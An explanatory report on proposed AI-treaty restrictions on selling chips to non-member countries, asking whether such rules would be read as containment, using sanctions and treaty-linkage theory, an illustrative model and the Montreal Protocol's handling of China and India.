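# Would trade restrictions on countries outside an AI agreement be read as containment, and would that keep them out?

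## What restrictions on outside countries have been proposed for an AI agreement?

An international AI agreement would be a treaty setting common limits on how companies and state laboratories build advanced AI systems. Several researchers have sketched agreements whose members would also refuse to sell AI chips, the machines that make them or, in some versions, AI models to non-parties, the countries that have not joined. As of December 2026, no AI treaty with such a non-party trade restriction exists. The closest measures in force are export controls, national laws that ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a license for it. The United States has used them since October 2022 to restrict China's purchases of advanced chips.

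A treaty that denied chips to outsiders would cut off the same goods as the American controls do, through many of the same suppliers. A government in Beijing or New Delhi might conclude that the treaty was American policy under an international name. A containment reading is the belief that a restriction is meant to hold down a rival state's power, whether or not that state complies with rules, and not to serve its stated purpose. If outside governments read the treaty this way, a rule meant partly to encourage them to join might keep them out.

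### Free-riding and the two aims of a restriction

A state free-rides on a treaty when it stays out but still benefits from the members' restraint. Suppose forty countries require companies to test their largest AI models before release. The tests cost money and delay products. A country outside the treaty that skips the tests still benefits from the lower chance of an accident elsewhere, and its companies reach the market sooner. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warn of a "race to the bottom", in which states weaken their rules to give their own firms an edge. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses the term "compute haven", modelled on "tax haven", for a country that sets itself up as an unregulated home for large-scale computing.

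If a treaty halts AI development outright, a country that stays outside could defeat the purpose of the halt by continuing development. That is a more serious problem than unfairness to the members, or than the weakening of an emissions treaty when a country stays out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the paper estimates that the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk that advanced AI escapes human control.

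Trade restrictions on countries outside an agreement can have two aims. The first is to stop dangerous AI development from moving to those countries, by ensuring that developers who relocate there can't get chips. The second is to make staying out bad enough for a country that its government prefers to join. Proposals usually have both aims, but a restriction can achieve one without the other. A ban that kept every chip out of a country for thirty years would achieve the first aim completely but fail at the second, because the country would still not have joined.

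A restriction meant to get a country to join and one meant to contain it look the same to that country, because both cut off its supply of chips. Its government can try to find out whether the supply would resume if it complied. If so, the restriction is a condition the country can meet; otherwise it works as containment, whatever its designers intended. A proposal's terms for letting a country in therefore matter at least as much as the harshness of the ban.

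### Why chips

Developers of advanced models need algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are information, which is easy to copy. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Trager and colleagues note that when one actor holds chips, another cannot hold the same ones. Usage in AI governance reflects this difference, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that "non-proliferation" typically refers to chips.

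Counting chips works because training a large model takes many of them. Analysts measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to perform 10²² operations. The same chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴, the level above which their proposed treaty would ban training, so a few stray chips matter far less than a warehouse of them.

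These chips also come from few firms. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. A stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers is a chokepoint. Belfield compares this with nuclear trade, where each sensitive item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip chain have one to three. He infers that a restriction would need active help from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

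He counts all of them as either the United States or its allies. That makes a restriction easy to organise, and it means all the enforcers would be on the same side of the rivalry.

Chip controls would still be imperfect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a stock of chips that looks harmless today will look less harmless later. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a country with copied models and modest hardware could still do a lot. China also has a domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips, as the MIRI paper acknowledges.

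### What members would refuse to sell

Trager and colleagues propose the broadest trade restrictions. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, based on whether their regulators hold AI companies to a minimum standard. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export AI models, finished products and inputs such as specialised chips to those countries. The proposal is modelled on civil aviation, where a United Nations agency audits each country's safety oversight and the American regulator can bar airlines from countries that fall short. An optional clause would make imposing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Treaty members normally have to find the political will to punish an outsider, but under this clause they would do so by default, and states that wanted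 to spare an outsider would have to organise to change the rules.

Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" is narrower. He models it on Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states outside the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system. Members would likewise withhold large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips from any state that an International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. The rule would cover only the latest data-centre chips, which he estimates are under 1 percent of all high-end chips, and the very advanced equipment for making them. It would come last, after a chip registry, audits of who holds which chips, and security features built into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical means for checking compliance,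 still treats the agreement as a proposal.

MIRI's draft is the strictest of the three. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips and manufacturing capacity that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Article VI turns this into a trade rule. Chip sales between parties carry a presumption of approval and sales to non-parties a presumption of denial, which in practice comes close to a ban. (Chipmaking equipment faces a harder test even between parties.)

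The draft also restricts advanced chips other than AI chips, which parties could sell to non-parties only with authorisation and tracking. Its definition of "advanced" starts at the 28-nanometre generation, which is old enough to include many chips used in ordinary electronics. Non-parties could still rent monitored AI chips inside member countries over the internet, though Scher and colleagues note that members could block this too. Under Article XII, a party may respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project, inside or outside the member states, with cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. An outside government would read the chip ban together with that article.

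### Who decides, and what joining earns

In the certification scheme, the organisation assesses each country, and national governments apply the trade restrictions under their own laws. Trager and colleagues want a board with seats for both leading and non-leading AI states, designed to stop anyone using the organisation "for political ends outside of its mandate". A certified country keeps its access to members' markets and can have the organisation monitor its companies on its behalf, which would suit states too small to run their own regulator.

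According to a footnote in the proposal, certification would likely be "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for receiving chip exports, because other considerations already shape today's controls. Washington could therefore refuse a sale even if China passed every audit. On the test set out above, this is the scheme's weakest point, because China could meet the import rule but might not be able to meet the export rule.

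Belfield proposes that a state that signs a verifiable commitment and passes inspection may buy state-of-the-art chips in bulk. A state that fails can comply later and ask for reassessment. He lists three things that could keep China out of the International AI Agency: the general antagonism between China and the United States, Chinese objections to the American-led chip controls, and Western fear of Chinese espionage. He therefore thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. In that case, China's compliance would be judged by allies of its rival.

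In MIRI's draft, by contrast, the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which acts by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs inspections and approves chip transfers. Such a treaty could hardly contain China without its consent. MIRI also lists the loss of the American technological lead among the plan's drawbacks.

The terms are harder for other countries. The Council may add members or invite other states to deliberate, but it can amend the treaty by its own consensus alone. A party gets chips, the right to run them under supervision and, according to the paper, freedom from the "protective response" that an unsupervised chip programme would invite. In return, it must place every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents in a declared site open to monitoring. If it withdraws, it must give twelve months' notice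 and surrender or disable those clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. India or Brazil might well call this a two-power monopoly, though they would have little reason to call it American containment of China.

### What the authors expect outsiders to do

Trager and colleagues treat outside countries mainly as traders, and argue that the threat of losing members' markets gives every state a reason to join. They see some political problems. Less advanced states will be "wary of exclusion" from decisions about a technology that affects them, and a club of aligned countries would lose legitimacy with the rest, who would then comply less. They also observe that existing export control clubs keep technology away from "geopolitical rivals", and they propose to learn from those clubs' practices. They do not discuss whether a rival would see the new arrangement as another such club, although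 they published ten months after the American chip controls began. They come closest in a legal appendix, where they argue that the restrictions would be compatible with world trade law so long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, but a trade tribunal's ruling on that point might not change China's view of the restrictions.

Belfield addresses the problem most directly. He expects critics to say that his agreement, like the NPT, unfairly divides the world into countries that may have a dangerous capability and countries that may not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that could "chafe". He also grants that the agreement could look like further antagonism towards China. He replies that this would not be completely fair, because the controls at the time cut off all of China's access to advanced chips, while his agreement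 at least offers a way to regain it.

The reply has some merit, but it shows only that the agreement would be milder than the embargo he describes. It gives China no reason to believe that the way back is real. He also says that the existing controls aim mainly to limit adversaries, China in particular, and presents the agreement as an extension of them, so a Chinese official could argue from his paper alone that the agreement is containment.

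Scher and colleagues are the most confident. They think a coalition that included both the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, "even if some are reluctant", through the two powers' influence, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. They acknowledge that militarily and economically strong countries will join only if it serves their interests. As precedents for the chip rule, they cite the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Cold War committee through which Western countries embargoed the communist bloc (CoCom), and recent American chip controls, which they call "especially relevant". They use these examples to show that governments can run such a rule, and the examples do support that. But CoCom and the American chip controls were each aimed at rivals, and the commentary on the chip rule doesn't cover how those rivals interpreted them.

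All of this is forecasting, by researchers at mostly British and American institutions, about governments that have never faced such a treaty.

### Three claims that need separating

Critics of restrictions on countries outside an agreement tend to conflate three claims: that outsiders will see the restrictions as containment, that they will resent them, and that they will therefore not join. The first is about what a government believes the restrictions are for, the second is about how it feels about their cost and fairness, and the third is a prediction of what it will do.

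Any of these can be true without the others. The Emirates might be furious at losing chips without believing that anyone wants to hold them back. A government might assume the worst about American motives and still sign, because it wants the chips more than it wants to protest. Belfield relies on a similar idea when he argues that a regime, once in place, gives states a reason to take part "whether they initially agreed with it or not". A country with no grievance might still stay out because it cannot afford a regulator or makes its own chips.

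Believing that the restrictions are meant as containment and resenting them also affect a government's decision to join in different ways. A government that believes the real purpose is to keep its country weak expects that complying will not restore trade, so accession (the formal act of joining) would bring only inspections. Resentment doesn't change what a government expects to gain from joining, but it makes the agreement politically harder to accept at home. Better terms or money might overcome that difficulty, but they would do much less to persuade a government that does not expect the other side to keep its word.

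The claims also need different evidence. Angry speeches by officials are good evidence of resentment. They are weaker evidence that a government believes it is being contained, since it may complain of containment to win better terms, and even weaker evidence of what it would sign.

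## When does a threat of exclusion bring states in, and when does it keep them out?

Economists who study environmental treaties have mostly asked how a trade threat can stop free-riding, while political scientists who study sanctions have focused on why countries accept enormous losses rather than give in to a rival. The economists are more hopeful that threats can work, partly because the countries in their models have no enemies. Both bodies of work matter here because chip restrictions in an AI treaty would affect China as well as countries that have no quarrel with the members.

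### How a trade threat can tip countries into a treaty

*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 1999) begins with the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. Protecting the climate has roughly this structure, and no world government can make a sovereign state sign a treaty. Barrett then adds a ban on trade between members and outsiders. Countries still outside lose another market each time a country joins, so a country may prefer to stay out while membership is small and to join once it is large. The size at which its preference switches is the tipping point.

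Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, put this into algebra. In a stripped-down version of their model, a country saves an amount *g* by staying out and contributing nothing, and each member's trade barrier costs it an amount *t*. It prefers to join once the number of members *k* is large enough that

*k* × *t* > *g*.

In their laboratory experiment, *g*, the amount a country saves by staying out, was 3. If an outsider lost 0.5 (an illustrative figure) from each member's trade barrier, the tipping point would be six members. With five members, an outsider would lose 2.5 in trade but save 3, so it would stay out. With seven, it would lose 3.5, so it would join. The full model also includes members' gains from their own tariffs, but a country that refuses to sell chips gains no tariff revenue and loses customers.

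In this model, a treaty can fail even though every country would be happy inside it, because no country wants to be among the first few members. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, propose bringing the trade penalties into force only once membership has passed the tipping point. They tested this by having groups of players vote on whether to link trade to a shared public good. One rule committed the whole group to the linked game if a single player voted for it, while the other required a majority at least as large as the tipping point. Groups attempted linkage more often under the single-vote rule, but they coordinated less often and earned less than under the majority rule. They add that the approach worked only if the majority's agreement committed its members.

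The threat also works only if members would want to carry it out, since refusing to trade hurts both sides. Barrett thinks the ozone treaty's threat was credible because members feared "leakage", the movement of production to countries outside. Members of an AI treaty would have a similar fear of the compute havens that Belfield describes. But an AI treaty's leverage would depend less on how many countries joined than on which ones. Five countries control the advanced chip supply, so an outsider could lose nearly all of it as soon as those five had joined, even if most of the world had agreed to nothing.

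Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, worries about penalties of that kind. He asks who should decide what a country ought to do and how severely to punish it, and warns that blunt restrictions in support of an unfair agreement could start a trade war. He had earlier argued that sanctions are acceptable only against free-riders, because some countries cause damage but have no interest in preventing it. A government that thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy would deny that it is free-riding. The ozone treaty compensated poorer members for their costs, which in his view made its threat fairer. In *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), a pamphlet for the British think tank Policy Exchange, he traces the legitimacy of the ozone penalties to "a process giving every party a voice".

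Outsiders may also retaliate. The economist William Nordhaus, whose "climate club" is the best-known proposal of this type, assumed that all countries would agree in advance not to. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that such a promise isn't credible. When they allow retaliation, joining is at best worthwhile only if enough others join, and linking the agreement to trade achieves nothing in more cases than it does without retaliation. Schneider and Hagen, in *Boon or Bane?*, make the same criticism of most earlier studies that found import tariffs effective, and it is a serious one when the outsider is as large as China.

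### Why rivals concede less

In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) argues that a government that yields to economic pressure gives up the concession itself and may also weaken its position in the next dispute. The country applying the pressure may come out stronger, and the one that yields may look easy to push around. This second loss is small between allies, who expect few serious conflicts, but between adversaries it can outweigh the trade lost by refusing. The paradox is that governments are keenest to sanction their adversaries, who have the most reason to refuse.

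After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product but did not get it to give up any Kuwaiti territory. A year later, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it from building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused to stop and lost the June 1992 election, partly for that reason. The new government agreed to freeze new settlements. The pressure on Israel was milder than the pressure on Iraq, came from the United States alone, and included no threat of force.

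The cases differ in so many ways that they illustrate the theory more than they test it. Drezner tests his model with statistical analyses of sanctions episodes and with case studies of Russian pressure on fourteen other former Soviet republics and American pressure on both Koreas over their nuclear programmes. He concludes that it explains more cases, and more of the variation in outcomes, than the alternatives do.

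Sanctions can still work on rivals. Drezner's predictions also depend on how much more a standoff hurts the target than the country imposing the sanctions. He expects an adversary to make minor concessions if that difference is small and moderate ones if it is large. He expects significant concessions only when the difference is large and the two sides foresee little conflict.

The historical record may also make pressure look weaker than it is. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, points out that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should do so before they begin. Most successes would then come at the threat stage, and a researcher who counts only imposed sanctions would miss them. Barrett makes the same point about trade penalties in treaties, which are never imposed if they work perfectly.

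A rival might respond to a chip ban with a moderate concession, such as publishing safety rules or opening talks. That could fall well short of joining an AI treaty, which would mean letting inspectors into its data centres. Drezner, however, studied demands that one side made of another. A treaty that imposed the same limits and inspections on the United States would shift the balance of power less than one-sided demands would, so his theory may overstate China's resistance to it.

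His later slides for MIT Seminar XXI, an American course on foreign policy, list conditions for sanctions to succeed. These include low expectations of future conflict, a well-defined demand, and the absence of "black knights", outside countries that make up for the lost trade. He writes that it is unclear whether sanctions deter great powers.

### A threat needs a promise

Iraq's refusal is puzzling even on Drezner's account, since losses that large might have produced at least moderate concessions. Saddam Hussein may have refused partly because he did not expect concessions to end the pressure. Drezner notes that the sanctions also had the unstated aim of removing him from power.

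The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1966 that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice". A threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if they believe that stopping will prevent the shot. A threat against a state likewise needs an assurance, a credible promise that the state will be spared or given access if it complies.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so. A strong state can easily carry out a threat, but it can just as easily make new demands after the target complies. On this view, American control of chokepoints in the chip supply chain makes a promise of future supply harder to believe. They propose that strong states build a reputation for restraint by leaving alone countries that have complied in the past.

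They tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 American adults, who played advisers to the US government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu Islands. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents who read that China had kept the deal trusted its promises more and were about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand. They found China's threat just as credible as the other respondents did, so restraint towards Vietnam had not made China look weak.

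When ordinary Americans were asked about a fictional military crisis, greater Chinese power lowered their trust in China's promises, as the theory predicts. But it also made them less willing to resist overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. This counts against a simple claim that harsher pressure backfires. Cebul and colleagues suggest that the result could reverse when the target already believes the threat, since extra power then adds little fear but still reduces trust. China is probably in that position on chips, having lived under American controls since 2022. However, respondents' reactions to a fictional crisis are very different from a government's decision to join an agreement, and officials in Beijing have much more history to go on than one deal with Vietnam.

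Cebul and colleagues also give real cases, including Libya's. Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought and received American assurances against regime change before Libya dismantled its nuclear programme in 2003. This is some of the best evidence that pressure can move a rival when it comes with a believable promise. But any government weighing a similar promise now knows that the United States took part in the 2011 military intervention against his regime.

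In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), which uses the Iranian nuclear negotiations as its case, Reid Pauly describes an assurance dilemma, in which the steps a government takes to make its threat more severe and believable undermine its promise to stop if the target complies. He makes the same argument in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. For example, a coalition that spends years building a system to deny chips to China acquires officials and laws devoted to denial, and China may doubt that the members would dismantle that system on the day China signed.

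### Pressure and opinion at home

A leader who wants to join must also be able to defend the decision at home. A common claim is that sanctions produce a rally effect, in which citizens unite behind their government against the foreign power. If a chip ban had this effect, joining the agreement could look like surrender.

The evidence is mixed. In an article for Riddle, a site on Russian affairs, the political scientist Timothy Frye explains that the jump in the Russian government's approval in March 2014 is weak evidence of the effect of sanctions, because the annexation of Crimea came at almost the same time. To separate the two, he ran survey experiments in Russia in late 2016 and early 2017. He reports in *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* that information about the sanctions did not rally respondents behind their government and led some groups to withdraw support from it, but it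 also lowered support for the country imposing the sanctions.

Farzanegan and Gholipour (2026), in *Economic Sanctions and Nationalist Solidarity*, use World Values Survey responses from 2005 and 2020 to describe patterns consistent with a rally in Iran. Much besides sanctions could have changed Iranian opinion over those fifteen years. Frye's experiments are better at isolating a cause, though they measure reactions to information rather than to years of hardship.

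Other work suggests that the reaction depends on how people see the foreign power. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2021), in *Coercion and Provocation*, found strong evidence in survey experiments that coercion can stiffen resolve, probably because of concerns about honour, vengeance and reputation. Liou, in the dissertation *Three Essays on the Initiation*, found that citizens of targeted countries turned against human rights values when they heard competing accounts from the sanctioning country and their own government. Seeing the sanctioning country as a threat was a key factor. By analogy, if people see trade restrictions as containment, joining the agreement could become politically harder at home, and the expected reward could fall.

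### An illustrative model of the decision to join

A small model can combine these arguments. It is illustrative, and none of its numbers come from data. A government thinks there is a probability *p* that the members' real motive is containment, and a probability 1 − *p* that it is safety. It joins if

(1 − *p*)(*A* + *D*) + *M* > *C* + *pS*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Access gained by joining | 4 |
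| *D* | Added loss from staying out | 2 |
| *M* | Side payments to the new member | 1 |
| *C* | Cost of compliance, including inspections | 3 |
| *S* | Political cost of yielding to a rival | 4 |

A government that joins receives the side payment and must comply with the agreement, whatever the members' motive. If their motive is safety, joining also gives it access to chips and spares it the added loss from exclusion. If their motive is containment, it expects them to keep denying it chips after it signs, so it gets neither benefit and has also yielded to a rival.

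With the example values, the government joins only if *p* is below 0.4. In general the threshold is

*p*\* = (*A* + *D* + *M* − *C*) / (*A* + *D* + *S*).

The factor 1 − *p* is the assurance. For Barrett's countries *p* is zero, so the inequality reduces to *A* + *D* + *M* > *C*, and a harsher penalty always helps bring them in. Drezner's conflict expectations and the rally effects enter mostly through *S*.

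If the members double the added loss from staying out, from 2 to 4, the threshold rises only from 0.4 to 0.5. If the harsher ban also convinces the government that containment is more likely, and raises its *p* by more than 0.1, the government ends up further from joining than before. For example, a government with a *p* of 0.39 would join under the milder ban but stay out if the harsher ban raised its *p* to 0.52.

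A government that starts with *p* at 0.6 is harder to bring in. The added loss would have to exceed 7, more than triple the original figure, even if the extra pressure did not change its beliefs. If the pressure raised *p* to 0.7, the loss would have to exceed 12. So very harsh denial can still work in this model, as it sometimes does on real rivals, provided suspicion rises more slowly than the loss.

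Other changes of the same size do at least as well:

| Change from the example | Threshold for joining |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Added loss from staying out rises from 2 to 4 | 0.50 |
| Political cost of yielding falls from 4 to 2 | 0.50 |
| Side payments rise from 1 to 3 | 0.60 |
| Cost of compliance falls from 3 to 1 | 0.60 |

Side payments have more effect than denial here because the government receives the money whatever the coalition's motive. This assumes that members pay in advance. If they paid yearly, and a coalition seeking containment would stop paying, a side payment of 3 would produce a threshold of only about 0.46.

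### How signals change the estimate

A government uses Bayes' rule to revise *p* as it watches what the members do and say. It compares how likely a given signal would be if the motive were containment with how likely it would be if the motive were safety, and weights each likelihood by how probable it thought that motive was beforehand.

Take a government with a *p* of 0.6. The members announce an exemption under which any outsider that keeps to the treaty's limits can buy chips without joining. Coalitions bent on containment would rarely offer this, because it would supply the rival they wanted to hold back. Say the probability of seeing the exemption is 0.2 under containment and 0.7 under a safety motive. The new estimate is

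(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30.

That is below the threshold of 0.4, so the government now joins. (The exemption would also give it a third option, to comply from outside, which the inequality ignores.)

Now suppose that, with no exemption on offer, a member's president gives a speech promising national dominance in AI. Say leaders who want containment give such speeches with probability 0.9, and leaders who care about safety give them with probability 0.6, because such speeches are popular at home. The estimated probability that the leader wants containment then rises from 0.6 to 0.54 / 0.78, or about 0.69.

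Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* gives a rival reason to take the speech seriously, even though it is only words. In its model of crisis bargaining, such statements can change what a state believes about an adversary's intentions, because a threatened state has options besides backing down or fighting, such as mobilising troops.

If the government sees both the exemption and the speech, and treats them as independent evidence, *p* ends at about 0.39 and the government barely joins. A second independent speech raises *p* to 0.49, and the government stays out. If *p* began at 0.9, the exemption alone would lower it only to 0.72, so one good clause in a treaty is probably not enough to bring in a country that has already made up its mind.

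### What the model leaves out

The inequality treats the treaty as a conditional trade deal, and its largest omission is the government's own fear of AI. A government that expects uncontrolled AI to kill its citizens has a reason to join that is unrelated to chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes this fear when it models the decision to join, which depends on each side's chance of winning an AI race, the value it places on winning and its estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Even a country with an 80 percent chance of winning might rationally join, given plausible values for the other two. A country that is far ahead, places a high value on winning and sees little danger would not join unless its rival offered concessions.

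*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise suggests that the incentive to sign may be sensitive to the capability gap between the leading state and the next. It assumes that states willing to negotiate limits would probably share the belief that AI is dangerous, and cites the leading figures from the United States and China who signed a 2023 statement on the risk. Researchers' signatures are weak evidence of what a government believes, and the assumption doesn't cover the hardest cases, which are governments unwilling to negotiate.

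The treaty's terms also affect whether joining is worthwhile. MIRI's draft, which Scher and colleagues intend to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, would let a new member buy chips but not use them to train models above the treaty's limit. Access to chips would therefore be worth less than under a certification scheme, and compliance would be more burdensome. A country that learns to make its own advanced chips would lose less by staying out, so the threat of exclusion may weaken over time.

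The groups that influence a government's decision can have different estimates of *p*. Its military may assume containment while its technology companies want the chips, and the decision may depend on who takes part in it. American officials, for their part, may sincerely fear an AI disaster and also want to stay ahead of China, and a promise made by one administration may not bind the next.

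## Why did China and India not treat the ozone treaty's trade restrictions as containment?

The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, barred its members from trading certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. It is the best-known treaty with such a restriction. China and India stayed out at first and spent years criticizing its terms, mostly over money, patents and fairness, but both had joined by the middle of 1992. There is little sign that either government thought the restrictions were meant to hold it down as a rival, so their *p* in the model above seems to have been low.

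The treaty mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, a gas that blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation. A thinner ozone layer leads to more skin cancer, more cataracts and smaller harvests. CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released, so one large country outside the treaty could cancel out the members' cuts.

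### The steps of Article 4

According to Rajan's *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues* (1994), developed countries said the trade restrictions were meant to protect members' industries from outside competitors, give countries an incentive to join, and stop producers from moving to countries that hadn't joined. The AI proposals have much the same aims.

The restrictions are in Article 4 of the treaty and took effect in stages. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) gives these dates:

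| Date | What members had to do |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1990 | Stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties |
| 1 January 1992 | List products that contain the chemicals, then ban imports of them from non-parties within a year of the list taking effect |
| 1 January 1993 | Stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties |
| 1 January 1994 | Decide whether they could also ban or restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them |

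The last step could have affected goods such as electronics, which some manufacturers cleaned with CFC solvents. Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, points out a weakness in both product rules: a member that objected to a list did not have to apply it.

In the 1987 text, the export ban applied only to developing members. Rich members faced a milder penalty. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 rich members would no longer be able to subtract exports to non-parties. A rich country that made 100 tons of CFCs and sold 20 to a non-party would have counted 80 tons against its limit in 1992 but 100 tons in 1993. In June 1990, members meeting in London extended the ban to all members.

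Members also had to discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, and stop offering new subsidies and credits for those exports. These rules did not cover equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals, or technology that promoted alternatives. Members were therefore withholding a technology they were giving up themselves, and could still sell its replacement to outsiders.

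A country could avoid the trade bans without joining the treaty. Paragraph 8 of Article 4 let members trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and with Article 4, and if it had submitted data to prove this. Such a country would have had to cut its own CFC use and refuse to trade with non-parties that did not comply.

### The ten-year delay for developing countries

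Article 5 let developing members delay the treaty's cuts by ten years to meet their "basic domestic needs", if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year. During the delay, they could increase consumption up to that limit. China then had 1.1 billion people, so its limit was 330,000 tons a year. India's chief scientific adviser on ozone put Indian production in 1989 at 0.003 kilograms per person, a hundredth of the limit.

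The delay was so generous that it threatened the treaty's purpose. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* cites an estimate that annual CFC production would have more than doubled if China, India, Brazil and Indonesia had all joined and made full use of the delay.

Only parties to the treaty could use the delay it gave developing countries. Non-parties that complied with the treaty's controls were exempt from the trade restrictions, but the exemption refers to the main timetable. A developing country that wanted to trade from outside would apparently have had to meet the same deadlines as the United States, so joining was the easier way for India to comply.

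### What India and China objected to

India had little part in writing these rules. It made less than half a percent of the world's CFCs, saw ozone loss as mainly a problem for rich countries, and sent only an observer to Montreal. Rajan, whose Oxford thesis draws on interviews and confidential sources, found that the trade restrictions surprised the Indian government. The government then took more than a year to settle on a policy. Its scientists were reluctant to say that India was in danger, and it learned from talks with industry that India had something to lose. By 1989, India was producing about 7,000 tons of CFCs a year, could make 15,000, and had a surplus to export.

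China had invested in twelve CFC plants when fewer than one Chinese family in ten had a refrigerator. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) quotes a Chinese environmental official who expected his country to suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, because China had so many people. The official added that the call for modernisation was irresistible and that China would go on making the chemicals.

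Both governments set out their objections at a conference in London in March 1989. India's environment minister, Z. A. Ansari, argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. He called the treaty's promises of technical help "delightfully vague" and said a fund for poorer countries would be an application of the "polluter pays" principle, not charity. China called the treaty unfair and wanted rich countries to hand over the technology free of charge.

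The worry about cost was reasonable. A common CFC refrigerant sold for $0.50 a pound in 1987, and Talbot gives a projected price of $3 for a substitute in 1994. The Indian government estimated in June 1989 that switching would cost it $2 billion, and a later study put the figure at $1.2 billion. The treaty's members eventually agreed to cover such costs through a new Multilateral Fund.

India also objected to rules that treated rich and poor members differently, and at a meeting in Nairobi in 1989 it proposed changing three of them. Votes on tighter limits needed the support of countries that consumed at least half of the members' CFCs, which gave rich countries a veto. Only rich countries could withdraw from the treaty, at least as Rajan interprets the text. The export ban applied only to developing members. The parties changed all three rules in London the following year.

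The ban on exports to non-parties applied only to developing countries, and India had asked members either to lift it or to extend it to rich countries. Members chose to extend it. India was still a non-party, so it had helped bring about a stricter ban on trade with countries like itself. If India had thought the ban was meant to contain it, it would have had little reason to suggest extending it, although India made its own CFCs and so had less to fear from losing imports.

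The hardest dispute was over technology. A few Western companies were developing the substitutes, and India feared that it would have to close its own factories and buy from those companies. K. P. Fabian, the Indian ambassador in Helsinki, attended the members' meeting there in May 1989. He sent the environment ministry a strong warning that rich countries meant to help developing countries use the substitutes but not manufacture them, and would leave the terms to the market.

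India responded by trying to make technology transfer mandatory. A later opinion article in The Hindu cites the memoir of Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, who recalled that industrialised countries saw this demand as "environmental blackmail". According to the article, the provision failed after China softened its stance, and India then came under pressure as a holdout.

By the London meeting of June 1990, India had a new environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, who told rich countries that if they held on to their patents, "you may not have a world you need patents for". The two sides compromised on the last day. Rich countries promised to take "every practicable step" to transfer the technology on favourable terms, but did not guarantee it. In return, the amended treaty acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the money and technology they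 receive. A developing member that cannot comply because it lacks either may notify the secretariat, and the other members may not begin non-compliance procedures until they have met to consider its case. Gallagher reports that India took this to mean it could keep making CFCs if the technology did not arrive.

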